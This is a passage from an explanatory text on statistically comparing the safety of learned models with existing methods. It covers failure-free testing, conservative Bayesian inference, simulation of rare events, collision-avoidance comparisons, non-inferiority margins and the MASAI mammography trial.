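Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software, before anyone proposed neural networks for such tasks on today's scale. Their example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, so a single copy would run for over a million years on average before failing. They add that these systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies at once.

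Butler and Finelli also considered whether finding and fixing faults could shorten the test. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these results and extended it to the failure rate required of a flight control system. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

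The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could reach the same target in 1.3 years of testing, and one that receives one input a month could reach it in 16 days. A weld classifier is somewhat like this, but each trial needs a different radiograph, and someone has to establish what is really in the weld. Testers would run out of radiographs with reliable answers long before they ran out of computer time.

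According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate through statistical testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". A learned model that must meet an aviation target therefore needs evidence beyond statistical testing, or a system designed so that the model's errors alone cannot cause a catastrophe. The same problem arises in a milder form when a model is compared with human drivers, because their serious crashes are also rare.

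### Adding what engineers already believe

Engineers often have some reason to trust a model before the final test, such as experience with similar systems. The Bayesian method used in the weld study can use this, but it requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, which few engineers could justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many distributions fit that belief, and the calculation uses the one that least supports the claim the assessor wants to make.

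Call the assessor's prior confidence *θ*, the rate in the prior statement *g*, and the higher rate in the final claim *p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the least favourable distribution places probability *θ* at *g*, the worst rate that the statement allows. It places the rest just above *p*, the best rate at which the claim would be false. Bayes' rule then gives

confidence = *θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

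The next table shows how many failure-free trials an assessor would need to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| No prior statement (rule of three) | about 300 |

A weak prior statement does not help, because at 50% the assessor needs more trials than the rule of three requires, but a strong one saves a lot of testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for driverless vehicles, where high prior confidence could reduce the failure-free test miles to a feasible number. The saving is justified only if the assessor has good grounds for the prior statement. If there were no good reason for the 90%, a model that fails 2% of the time would still have a 19% chance of passing all 83 trials.

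Failure-free trials also cannot raise the assessor's confidence in the prior statement. Suppose the assessor starts out 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The least favourable distribution puts the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000, where a failure-free test is practically as likely. The assessor needs more information about the failure rate before testing can raise that confidence.

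A learned model will probably fail at some point during a long test, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests with failures. The assessor then also has to state the lowest plausible failure rate. Suppose this is 1 in a million, and the assessor starts out 80% confident that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 100. After 200 trials without a failure, that confidence rises to 96%. If one of the 200 trials fails, it drops to about 0.3%. This is because, under the least favourable distribution, the model is now either almost perfect or slightly worse than 1 in 100, and an almost perfect model would hardly ever fail so soon. Confidence would return to 95% only after about 1,070 trials in total, with no other failure. Most engineers would find this drop too severe, but they could reduce it only by defending a more detailed prior statement.

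The test records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) extends the method to classifiers that can fail in two ways. Its example is a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. In 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and misses two dangerous movements. A coarse log would show only four failures, or 0.008% of decisions. If 500 of the 50,000 decisions had called for an intervention, the monitor would have missed 0.4% of the dangerous movements, but an assessor with the coarse log could not rule out 0.8%, because all four failures might have been misses. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors using coarse records can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

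Even a detailed log doesn't directly show which decisions were right. When the monitor lets the car continue, later events usually reveal whether that was safe. But a safe outcome after the monitor makes the car brake doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad don't include errors in these simulations in their calculation.

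### Dividing the inputs into small cells

The traffic-light example used only three kinds of input. Dong and colleagues divide the inputs much more finely, into regions called cells, and calculate the model's overall probability of misclassification as

*λ* = Σᵢ Opᵢ × *λ*ᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. They estimate these quantities in four steps:

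1. Choose cells smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different correct labels, so that everything in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by smoothing the distribution of the data already collected.
3. Test the model on random inputs from each cell and count the errors.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency, add up the results, and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

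In the first example, Dong and colleagues classify points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. The model misclassifies 0.30% of inputs when every cell counts equally and 0.49% when cells are weighted by how often inputs fall in them in use. The weighted figure is higher because most errors occur near the boundary between the two classes, which runs through the middle of the square, where inputs are most common.

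However, the estimates are lower than the error rates that the same models had on ordinary test data:

| Example | Error rate on test data | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the models cope well with small changes to their inputs. Another likely cause is that the method has no labels for cells without data, so it takes the model's own majority answer there as correct. A model that is wrong throughout an empty cell therefore appears to make no errors in it. This would explain why the gap is nearly tenfold with sparse data and small with dense data. It would be unwise to base a safety decision on the lower figure without further labelled tests.

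Images are too complex to divide up completely, so for the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues compressed each image of about 200,000 numbers into 8, estimated the operational profile from the compressed data, and tested a random sample of regions around real images. They also assessed a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Its developers had trained one version on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, but its average precision on ordinary images fell from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. The assessment showed that this kind of training can reduce overall reliability if accuracy on ordinary images falls too far.

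The method also assumes that the collected data represent real use. Developers often collect similar numbers of each class, as in the weld study, regardless of how often each class occurs in use. Dong and colleagues suggest correcting the class proportions with historical data and expert knowledge. This is easier than labelling because estimating how often a class occurs does not require classifying every image correctly.

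### Simulating rare events

Simulation can produce far more trials than a test track, but a rare failure may still take too long to appear. If a crash occurs once in a million simulated journeys, engineers need about 100 million journeys to see 100 crashes and estimate the rate to within about 10%.

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into more common stages. For example, engineers simulate 1,000 journeys and keep the tenth in which a car came closest to a pedestrian. They start new journeys from those near misses and repeat the selection until some end in a crash. If reaching a crash takes six stages, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the probability of a crash is 1 in a million. This takes about 6,000 runs. Under ideal conditions, direct simulation would need nearly 20 million to be equally precise. Dong and colleagues use a version of this method to find rare classification errors.

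Importance sampling makes a hazard more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely its circumstances are in reality, *p*(*x*), compared with the simulation, *q*(*x*):

estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the runs that end in a crash

Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road on 1 journey in 100,000, and engineers make this happen in 5,000 of their 10,000 simulated journeys. If the car crashes in 50 of those 5,000 journeys and in no others, each crash is given a weight of 1/50,000, because the event is 50,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road. The estimated crash rate is then 1 in 10 million journeys. If pedestrians ran out only as often as they do on real roads, engineers would need to simulate 10 million journeys on average to see one crash.

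The correction relies on knowing how common the hazard is. If pedestrians actually run out on 1 journey in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake. The estimate also leaves out any hazard that nobody included in the simulator.

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used this general approach to estimate the crash rate of a complete driving program. TeraSim is an open-source traffic simulator whose vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians follow patterns learned from real traffic. It can also create dangerous events. One begins when a vehicle is less than 20 metres behind another that is travelling at least 5 metres per second more slowly, and can end in a rear-end collision. Sun and colleagues set the probabilities of these events to match real crash data. A learning algorithm then makes the events more frequent where they are most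 informative. Sun and colleagues say this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, was tested in about 6,000 simulated episodes that took 936 hours to run. Its estimated crash rate was 4.16 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 240 miles. The human rate used for comparison was 1.86 per million miles, or one crash every 540,000 miles, so Autoware's rate was about 2,000 times higher.

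That ratio covers only Autoware's planning, because Sun and colleagues gave it perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects. They do not explain which crashes the human figure includes, and counting every minor contact would give a much higher figure than counting only crashes reported to the police. The simulated rate may also include crashes that were mainly another driver's fault. In a separate demonstration, Autoware stopped hard when a car cut in, then moved off slowly and was hit from behind. Sun and colleagues report no comparison between Autoware's simulated crash rate and its rate on real roads.

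The result is still good evidence that this version of Autoware's planning was much more dangerous than an average driver. If the simulator exaggerated the crash rate a hundredfold, Autoware would still crash about 20 times as often as people, and errors by its cameras and other sensors would probably add crashes. A simulated rate of half the human rate would be much weaker evidence of safety, because a threefold underestimate by the simulator would reverse the conclusion. Before relying on such a close result, engineers should check that the simulator reproduces the record of a driving system with a long history on the road.

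Simulation is more dependable for comparing two versions of the same system, because many of the simulator's errors affect both. It can also expose specific failures that developers can reproduce on a test track.

### Changed conditions and correlated tests

The National Academies explain that most learning theory assumes a stable distribution of inputs, and that the resulting algorithms break down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". Engineers call this change distribution shift. If only the mix of conditions changes, they can correct for it by updating the operational profile. In the traffic-light example, moving to a sunnier city would mean giving the low-sun row a larger share. If the new city uses a different design of traffic light, the error rates in every row may be wrong, and only new tests can correct them.

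The weld networks did much worse on a second collection of radiographs. An inspector may also do worse with unfamiliar equipment, so a fair comparison would test both under the new conditions. Khlaaf recommends that developers define the conditions in which a system should work, which gives the operator a basis for withdrawing it when those conditions change. This works for changes the operator can check, such as a new X-ray machine, but not for changes that nobody notices. Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile continuously in service and using statistical tests to detect sudden changes.

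Test data can also contain much less information than their number suggests. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so a model that gets one right will probably get the next one right too. If *n* frames come from clips of *m* frames each, and errors within a clip have a correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent trials is about

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

If a test set has 100 frames from each of 100 clips, and errors within a clip have a correlation of 0.5, its 10,000 frames are worth about 198 independent trials. If the model makes no errors on them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on its error rate, instead of the 0.03% for 10,000 independent frames. Several crops from the same radiograph would cause a similar problem.

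Correlation also weakens safeguards that depend on repeated observations. Suppose a car goes through a red light only after misreading five frames in a row. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of error, the probability of five errors in a row is 1 in 10 billion. But low sun would spoil all five frames together, so the real probability could be close to that of a single error.

Assessors rarely know how strongly test results are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds this correlation to conservative Bayesian inference as a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. The assessor states how likely the tests are to be correlated, and the calculation again uses the least favourable distribution that fits. Salako and Muhammad recommend a similar check because the independence of a driverless car's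 successive decisions is "only approximate, at best".

### Labels, attacks and retraining

In many test sets, the answers treated as correct come from the same kind of expert that the model might replace, so the test cannot show that a model is better than those experts. Suppose inspectors label radiographs of 1,000 cracked welds and miss 50 of the cracks. A model that finds all 1,000 cracks appears to raise 50 false alarms, while a model that repeats the inspectors' mistakes gets a perfect score.

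Using several inspectors removes some individual mistakes, but not those that they all make. Independent evidence is better, such as cutting open the test pieces to check the defects, as the organisers of the first PANI trial did, or using welds with deliberately made flaws. Both methods are expensive, which limits the size of the test. A developer could train the model on cheap labels and keep the reliable ones for the final comparison, where the same welds would also reveal the inspectors' errors.

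Weighting by operational profile does not account for deliberate manipulation. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Such an image might occur by chance once in a billion inputs and add almost nothing to the calculated risk, but an attacker who knows about it can present it every time. The falsified weld films described earlier show that people sometimes have a motive for such manipulation, although those films were meant to deceive human readers. Engineers therefore have to analyse deliberate attacks separately, by asking who could alter the input, what they would gain and what would stop them.

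Testing a model on random small changes to an image shows how often such changes cause an error. This is useful for camera noise but does not rule out a harmful change that an attacker could find. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. But the National Academies report that developers of verification methods still test them on small data sets, and that the methods are orders of magnitude behind the perception models in current use. They add that simple changes to pixels often cannot represent natural changes such as different weather.

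Test results apply only to the model that was tested, and retraining creates a new one. An engineer can often work out which functions a one-line change to a conventional program could affect, but retraining can alter a neural network's response to any input, including those the old version handled correctly. Suppose a classifier completes 3,000 trials without a miss, which limits its miss rate to about 0.1%. If it is then retrained on images from a new machine and completes 100 further trials without a miss, the new results alone limit its miss rate to only about 3%.

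Discarding all the evidence from the earlier version may be too strict, since the two versions usually have a lot in common. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that uses conservative Bayesian inference to carry over some of this evidence, if the assessor can justify assuming that the change was an improvement. Rerunning the old test images can give some support for that assumption, as long as the developers did not use them in the retraining. Salako and Muhammad's example log records the software version with each decision, so an assessor can at least tell which model produced each result.

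Frequent updates make a model's risk harder to estimate, because each version may be in use too briefly to build up its own safety record. In work that Salako and Muhammad also describe, Bishop and colleagues propose deploying driverless cars in stages. The first stage is small enough to limit the harm if the prior belief in the cars' safety was wrong, and safe operation in each stage provides the evidence for expanding to the next.

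## When do two uncertain estimates show that one method is safer?

When an operator estimates the risk of a learned model and of the existing method, one estimate will almost always be lower, possibly only by chance. How much chance could affect the comparison depends on how the operator collects the evidence. The operator can test both methods on the same inputs, compare their records in service, or randomly assign cases to each method.

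### One hundred welds, examined twice

Suppose an inspector and a model each examine the same 100 defective welds. The inspector misses 10 and the model misses 6, including 4 that both miss.

| | Model finds the defect | Model misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector finds the defect | 88 | 2 |
| Inspector misses it | 6 | 4 |

The 88 welds that both get right and the 4 that both get wrong do not help to rank them. Only the 8 on which they disagree carry information. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2, in either direction, is

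*p* = 2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 2⁸ = 0.29

There is 1 way to get no heads in eight tosses, 8 ways to get one head and 28 ways to get two. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and *p* is the p-value. Researchers in many fields call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, and the p-value in this trial is well above that.

The model's miss rate was 4 percentage points lower than the inspector's, and the usual 95% interval for that reduction runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points. If they had examined separate batches of 100 defective welds and had the same miss rates, the interval would run from −3.5 to 11.5. The interval is narrower when both examine the same welds because neither can get an easier batch. Testers would need about 370 defective welds in total to get the narrower interval from separate batches.

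If a larger trial repeated these proportions exactly, 250 welds would be enough for a significant result (15 misses by the inspector alone and 5 by the model alone, *p* = 0.04). But the split will vary by chance, so the testers would need nearly 400 welds for an 80% chance of a significant result.

An operator who started with no opinion about how the disagreements would split could be about 91% confident after the trial that the model misses fewer defects, even though the p-value is 0.29. The p-value is not the probability that the model is no better. If the choice cannot wait and the two methods are otherwise equal, it makes sense to choose the model. A regulator who requires proof of an improvement would still be right to reject the evidence. Whether to pay for a larger trial first depends on the value of the information it would provide, as in the weld study.

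The test also counts every miss equally, so it can favour the riskier method, as accuracy did in the traffic-light example. That would happen here if the two defects that only the model missed were much more likely to cause failures than the six that only the inspector missed. The National Academies want public test sets divided into scenarios, each labelled with how severe the harm could be, but few public data sets exist for safety-critical work.

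A trial also needs sound welds. Without them, a model that labelled everything defective would get a perfect score, and an inspector who knew that every weld had a defect would look harder than usual. The developers should choose one version of the model before the trial. If they enter ten versions that are no better than the inspector, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

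### Two collision-avoidance systems in the same encounters

Simulation can supply far more paired cases than a weld trial. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which large commercial aircraft carry worldwide, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. It predicts both aircraft's paths as straight lines, then applies many rules that experts wrote by hand. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) compared TCAS II with its intended successor, ACAS X, in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*.

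ACAS X is not a learned model in the sense used here. Its developers wrote down the probabilities of different aircraft movements and pilot responses, and assigned a penalty to each near collision and each kind of alert. A computer then used dynamic programming to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and stored the results in a table. The developers adjusted the penalties and recalculated the table nine times in fifteen months.

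Holland and colleagues ran TCAS II and ACAS X through the same millions of encounters, generated from a model of nine months of American radar data. They counted a near collision when the aircraft came within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The risk ratio is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 3.60% for TCAS II and 1.48% for ACAS X, a reduction of 59%.

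| For every 10,000 near collisions without a system | TCAS II | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Near collisions the system fails to prevent | 198 | 67 |
| Near collisions the system causes | 162 | 81 |
| Total | 360 | 148 |

(The paper prints the equivalent of 190 for the first TCAS II figure, but only about 198 fits both the total and the stated improvement of 66%.) ACAS X also had to equal or beat TCAS II on every measure, including how often it alerted pilots unnecessarily. This is stricter than GAMAB, which would let an improvement on one measure make up for a loss on another. The first three versions would have failed because they ordered more disruptive climbs and descents than TCAS II. European researchers later tested ACAS X using a list of measures, each with a proposed threshold of acceptability, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the EU's partnership for air traffic research. Setting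 thresholds in advance makes it harder to pick whichever measure favours the new system.

The risk ratios are comparable only within one set of simulations. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 sample encounters with two versions of TCAS II and found a risk ratio of 1.59% for the newer one when both pilots follow the advice. The 1.48% for ACAS X is only 7% lower, but it comes from a different study, which probably assumed a different mix of equipment and pilot behaviour.

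With millions of encounters, chance hardly affects the result, but the simulator's assumptions still can. Giving both systems identical inputs cancels a simulator error only if the error affects both equally. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, found an error that affected the two systems unequally. Validation studies usually simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters, then correct the result for altimeter error. The Dutch study included random altimeter errors in the simulation and ran each encounter 20 times. In one group of encounters, the usual method had underestimated near collisions by 5% for TCAS II and 39% for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners.

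A small error in measured altitude can trigger a different sequence of advice. In two runs of one encounter with TCAS II, the vertical distance between the aircraft as they passed was 1,380 feet and 53 feet. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* suggests that ACAS Xa may be more affected than TCAS II because its developers tuned it with estimates made in the usual way. If so, they partly fitted the system to the simulator's mistakes. Developers risk the same problem when they repeatedly adjust a learned model and retest it on the same data.

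ACAS Xa still had an advantage in most of these simulations, but it was smaller. In encounters where aircraft both turned and changed their rate of climb, ACAS Xa had nearly 40% fewer near collisions than TCAS II with perfect sensors and 13% fewer with realistic errors. TCAS II did better in those encounters when pilots also varied in how quickly and strongly they responded. The study does not rank the two systems overall, because it used a development version of ACAS Xa, one altitude, and encounters that did not reflect the mix in any real airspace. It also cites a validation study with European encounters, which found that ACAS Xa reduced risk by 16% to 24% if pilots followed the advice and by 47% if one pilot did not.

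Whether pilots followed the advice affected the risk much more than the choice of system. In one set of simulations, each pilot had a 10% chance of ignoring all advice. If the two pilots decide independently, both ignore it in 1% of encounters, and neither system can then prevent a collision. When every pilot responded as the standard model assumes, at most 0.4% of the near collisions that were certain without a system still happened with either one. EU law now lets large aircraft carry either system, FlightGlobal reports, but an airline might reduce its risk more by training pilots to follow the advice than by changing the equipment.

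Engineers trained neural networks only to compress the table for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, because the table is too large for current avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulations. That result supports replacing the table with the networks, but it does not compare the networks with TCAS II.

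### Strength formulas for concrete beams

Engineers can also compare a design formula with a learned model by using both to predict the strength of beams that have already been loaded to failure. Researchers have made many such comparisons for the shear strength of concrete beams, using databases of tests from different laboratories. The learned models' predictions usually show less scatter than those of the formulas in design codes.

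Part of that advantage can come from how researchers make the comparison. Code formulas are deliberately cautious, and this caution raises measures of inaccuracy such as average error. In the JCSS figures given earlier, beams were on average 1.4 times as strong as predicted, with a standard deviation equal to 25% of that average. Multiplying each prediction by 1.4 would remove the bias without machine learning. The fair comparison is then between the remaining 25% scatter and the learned model's scatter.

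Randomly dividing the database into training and test beams also favours the learned model. Laboratories tend to test beams in series that share the same concrete and differ in only one or two dimensions, so a random division puts beams very similar to the training beams into the test set. Researchers can make the test more demanding by keeping whole series, or all the deepest beams, out of the training set.

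Even a real reduction in scatter does not justify a smaller safety factor for every beam. With the code formula and a factor of 1.5, about 0.2% of beams would be weaker than their design strength. A learned model with no bias on the database and a standard deviation of 10% would need a factor of only 1.34 to achieve the same 0.2%. Because the code formula is also conservative, a beam designed with the learned model would be 36% weaker on average than one designed with the formula for the same load.

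Suppose engineers use both methods for beams much deeper than any in the database. Relative to both sets of predictions, these beams are 10% weaker than those in the database, with an additional scatter of 17%. The share of beams weaker than the design assumes would rise to about 2% with the code formula and about 20% with the learned model. The learned model's smaller factor was adequate for the beams in the database but left little margin for beams that differ from them. A code committee could allow the smaller factor within a stated range of sizes and materials and require the code formula outside it.

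### Comparing failure rates in service

A driverless taxi and a human driver cannot make the same journey in the same traffic, so researchers compare their failure rates over separate journeys. If the new method has *x*₁ failures in exposure *n*₁, and the existing one has *x*₂ failures in exposure *n*₂, then

rate ratio = (*x*₁/*n*₁) / (*x*₂/*n*₂)

A ratio below 1 favours the new method. To get an approximate 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96*s*), where

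*s* = √(1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂)

Suppose a railway uses cameras with learned models at some level crossings, keeps attendants at others, and reviews video from both to count missed obstructions. In a year, the models miss 8 obstructions in 400,000 crossing-hours and the attendants miss 30 in 600,000. The rates are 20 and 50 per million hours, so the ratio is 0.4, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.87. The interval is entirely below 1, which is evidence that the models miss fewer obstructions.

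Exposure does not appear in *s* because precision depends on the failure counts, mainly the smaller one. Even if the railway knew the attendants' rate exactly, the interval would still run from 0.20 to 0.80. A safer method takes longer to measure precisely because it fails less often.

When one count is zero, the formula doesn't work, so the analyst has to use an exact method. Suppose three people die at the crossings with attendants and nobody dies at those with models. The crossings with attendants have 60% of the exposure, so if both methods were equally dangerous, the chance that all three deaths would happen there is 0.6³, or about 22%. That is too likely to happen by luck for the result to show that the models are safer.

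### How many miles?

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless vehicles would have to travel before their safety could be compared with that of human drivers. They used 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
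|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A test fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion.

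The first row is the rule of three applied to miles. For the last row, the formula is

*n* = (1 − *A*)(1.645 + 0.842)² / (*A*²*H*)

where *n* is the number of miles, *H* is the human rate per mile and *A* is the improvement as a fraction, here 0.2. The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Kalra and Paddock point out that without this term the answer is only about 5 billion miles, but a test of that length would miss the improvement half the time.

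The required distance falls quickly as the improvement grows. Vehicles with half the human death rate would need 1.1 billion miles, one tenth of the distance for a 20% improvement, while a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. The formula is unreliable for very large improvements because it uses an approximation that needs a reasonable number of failures. For an 80% reduction in deaths, it gives 177 million miles, fewer than even a perfect vehicle would need. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

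Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety, at least for deaths and injuries, by test driving alone before release. A commercial fleet accumulates miles much faster than their test fleet. Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, passed 200 million miles without a driver in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). That is enough miles for the injury column of the table but not for the deaths column.

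The calculation treats the human rate as known, but Kalra and Paddock point out that a single year's figures are only an estimate, many injuries and crashes go unreported, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They expect that a test allowing for this uncertainty would require even more miles. Chance has little effect on the human death rate, because the rate is based on more than 32,000 deaths in a year. It matters much more whether those deaths happened on roads, in vehicles and at speeds like those of the driverless fleet.

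### Making the exposure comparable

A comparison that ignores such differences can rank two methods the wrong way round. Suppose a company gives most of its simple welds to a model and most of its difficult nozzle welds to inspectors. It later re-examines 2,000 welds known to be defective:

| Type of weld | Missed by inspectors | Missed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10 of 200 (5%) | 72 of 900 (8%) |
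| Nozzle | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 112 of 1,000 (11%) |

The model misses less than half as many defects overall, but it does worse on both types of weld. Its total looks good only because 90% of its welds were simple, an example of Simpson's paradox. Because the counts in the table are large, the interval around the pooled ratio would be narrow, and the misleading result would look precise.

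To correct for this, the analyst calculates each method's miss rate for each type of weld, then averages the rates using the same mix of weld types for both methods. At a site where half the defective welds are simple and half are nozzles, the inspectors would miss 17.5% and the model 24%. For vehicles, the analyst might separate the miles by city, type of road, time of day and weather.

An analyst can match only on factors that somebody recorded. If a supervisor sends awkward-looking welds to an inspector without recording why, the model's simple welds will be easier than the inspectors' simple welds, and the table will still make the model look better than it is. An analyst can also match on too much. A driverless car that keeps to the speed limit may avoid crashes for that reason, so comparing it only with people driving at the same speed would remove part of its benefit. The analyst should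 match on conditions the car encounters, but not on those that result from how it drives.

Dividing the data in this way soon leaves too few failures in each group. A common remedy is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall rate. In a simplified version of Jang's model, where the average is over the logarithms of the rates, a city's own record has the weight

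*Z* = *Nτ*² / (*Nτ*² + 1)

Here *N* is the number of crashes in the city and *τ* measures how much the true rates differ between cities. If *τ* is 0.3, a city with 10 crashes has a weight of 0.47 and a city with 100 has a weight of 0.90.

Jang applied a fuller model to 648 Waymo crashes in four American metropolitan areas. The model gave each city's own record a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so each estimate came mostly from the overall average. This partial pooling clearly outperformed treating each city separately, but four cities are little evidence of how well any method would predict a fifth. The model also lets the crash rate change with each software release, because an average over all releases could hide an increase in danger from a recent update.

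### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that a model is as safe as the existing method, though developers sometimes conclude that it does. A small trial will usually find no significant difference even when the model is less safe. Suppose a model misses 20% of defects and an inspector misses 10%. If each examines a separate batch of 50 defective welds, the trial will find no significant difference more than 70% of the time.

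To show that a new method is no worse than an existing one, researchers have to decide before the trial how much worse would still be acceptable, which is called the non-inferiority margin. With a margin of 20%, the new method passes if the whole 95% interval for the ratio of its failure rate to the existing method's lies below 1.20. A small trial gives a wide interval, so the new method will probably fail, and researchers can no longer benefit from collecting too little data.

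Kalra and Paddock mention that a non-inferiority test can also reduce the data needed when the new method is probably better. If driverless vehicles actually cause 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it takes 11 billion miles of driving to show that they cause fewer. By the same formula, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that they are less than 10% worse.

Choosing the margin is a decision about safety, and it should depend on what people get in return for the added risk. A 20% margin might be acceptable for a system that frees scarce inspectors for more useful work, but not for one that only saves a little money. Increases in risk can also compound over successive replacements. If a company replaces a system four times, and each replacement has a failure rate 20% higher than the last, the final system has about twice the original failure rate (1.2⁴ = 2.07). Comparing every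 replacement with the original system prevents this.

### A randomised trial

Random allocation makes two groups comparable even in ways that nobody recorded. The largest randomized test of a learned model in an inspection task is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast). The trial randomly assigned women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI, in which software determined whether one or two radiologists would read the images and helped them detect cancers. The AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

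Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. An interval cancer, like a leak from a weld that passed inspection, is discovered without relying on the original reader's judgment. The margin was 20%.

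| Result | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers (*p* = 0.41).

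The AI group passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Recalculating the confidence interval shows that two more cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above the limit of 1.20. With so few cancers, a procedure equal to standard screening would have passed only about 23% of the time. The AI group passed because it had fewer interval cancers, and part of that difference may have been luck.

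The higher sensitivity was statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but it is harder to interpret. The published percentages imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the standard group, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers might have appeared after the two years, in which case finding them early could help, but others might never have caused harm. The interval cancer rate is therefore the better measure of whether the new procedure misses dangerous cancers.

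Gommers and colleagues say that AI-supported screening may be considered for clinical practice. Saving radiologists' time is the benefit that could justify a margin. AJMC (2026), a health care journal, quotes Gommers as saying that the time saved could let radiologists concentrate on other clinical work and might shorten waiting times. The trial tested a procedure that includes both software and radiologists, so it does not show how the software would perform alone.

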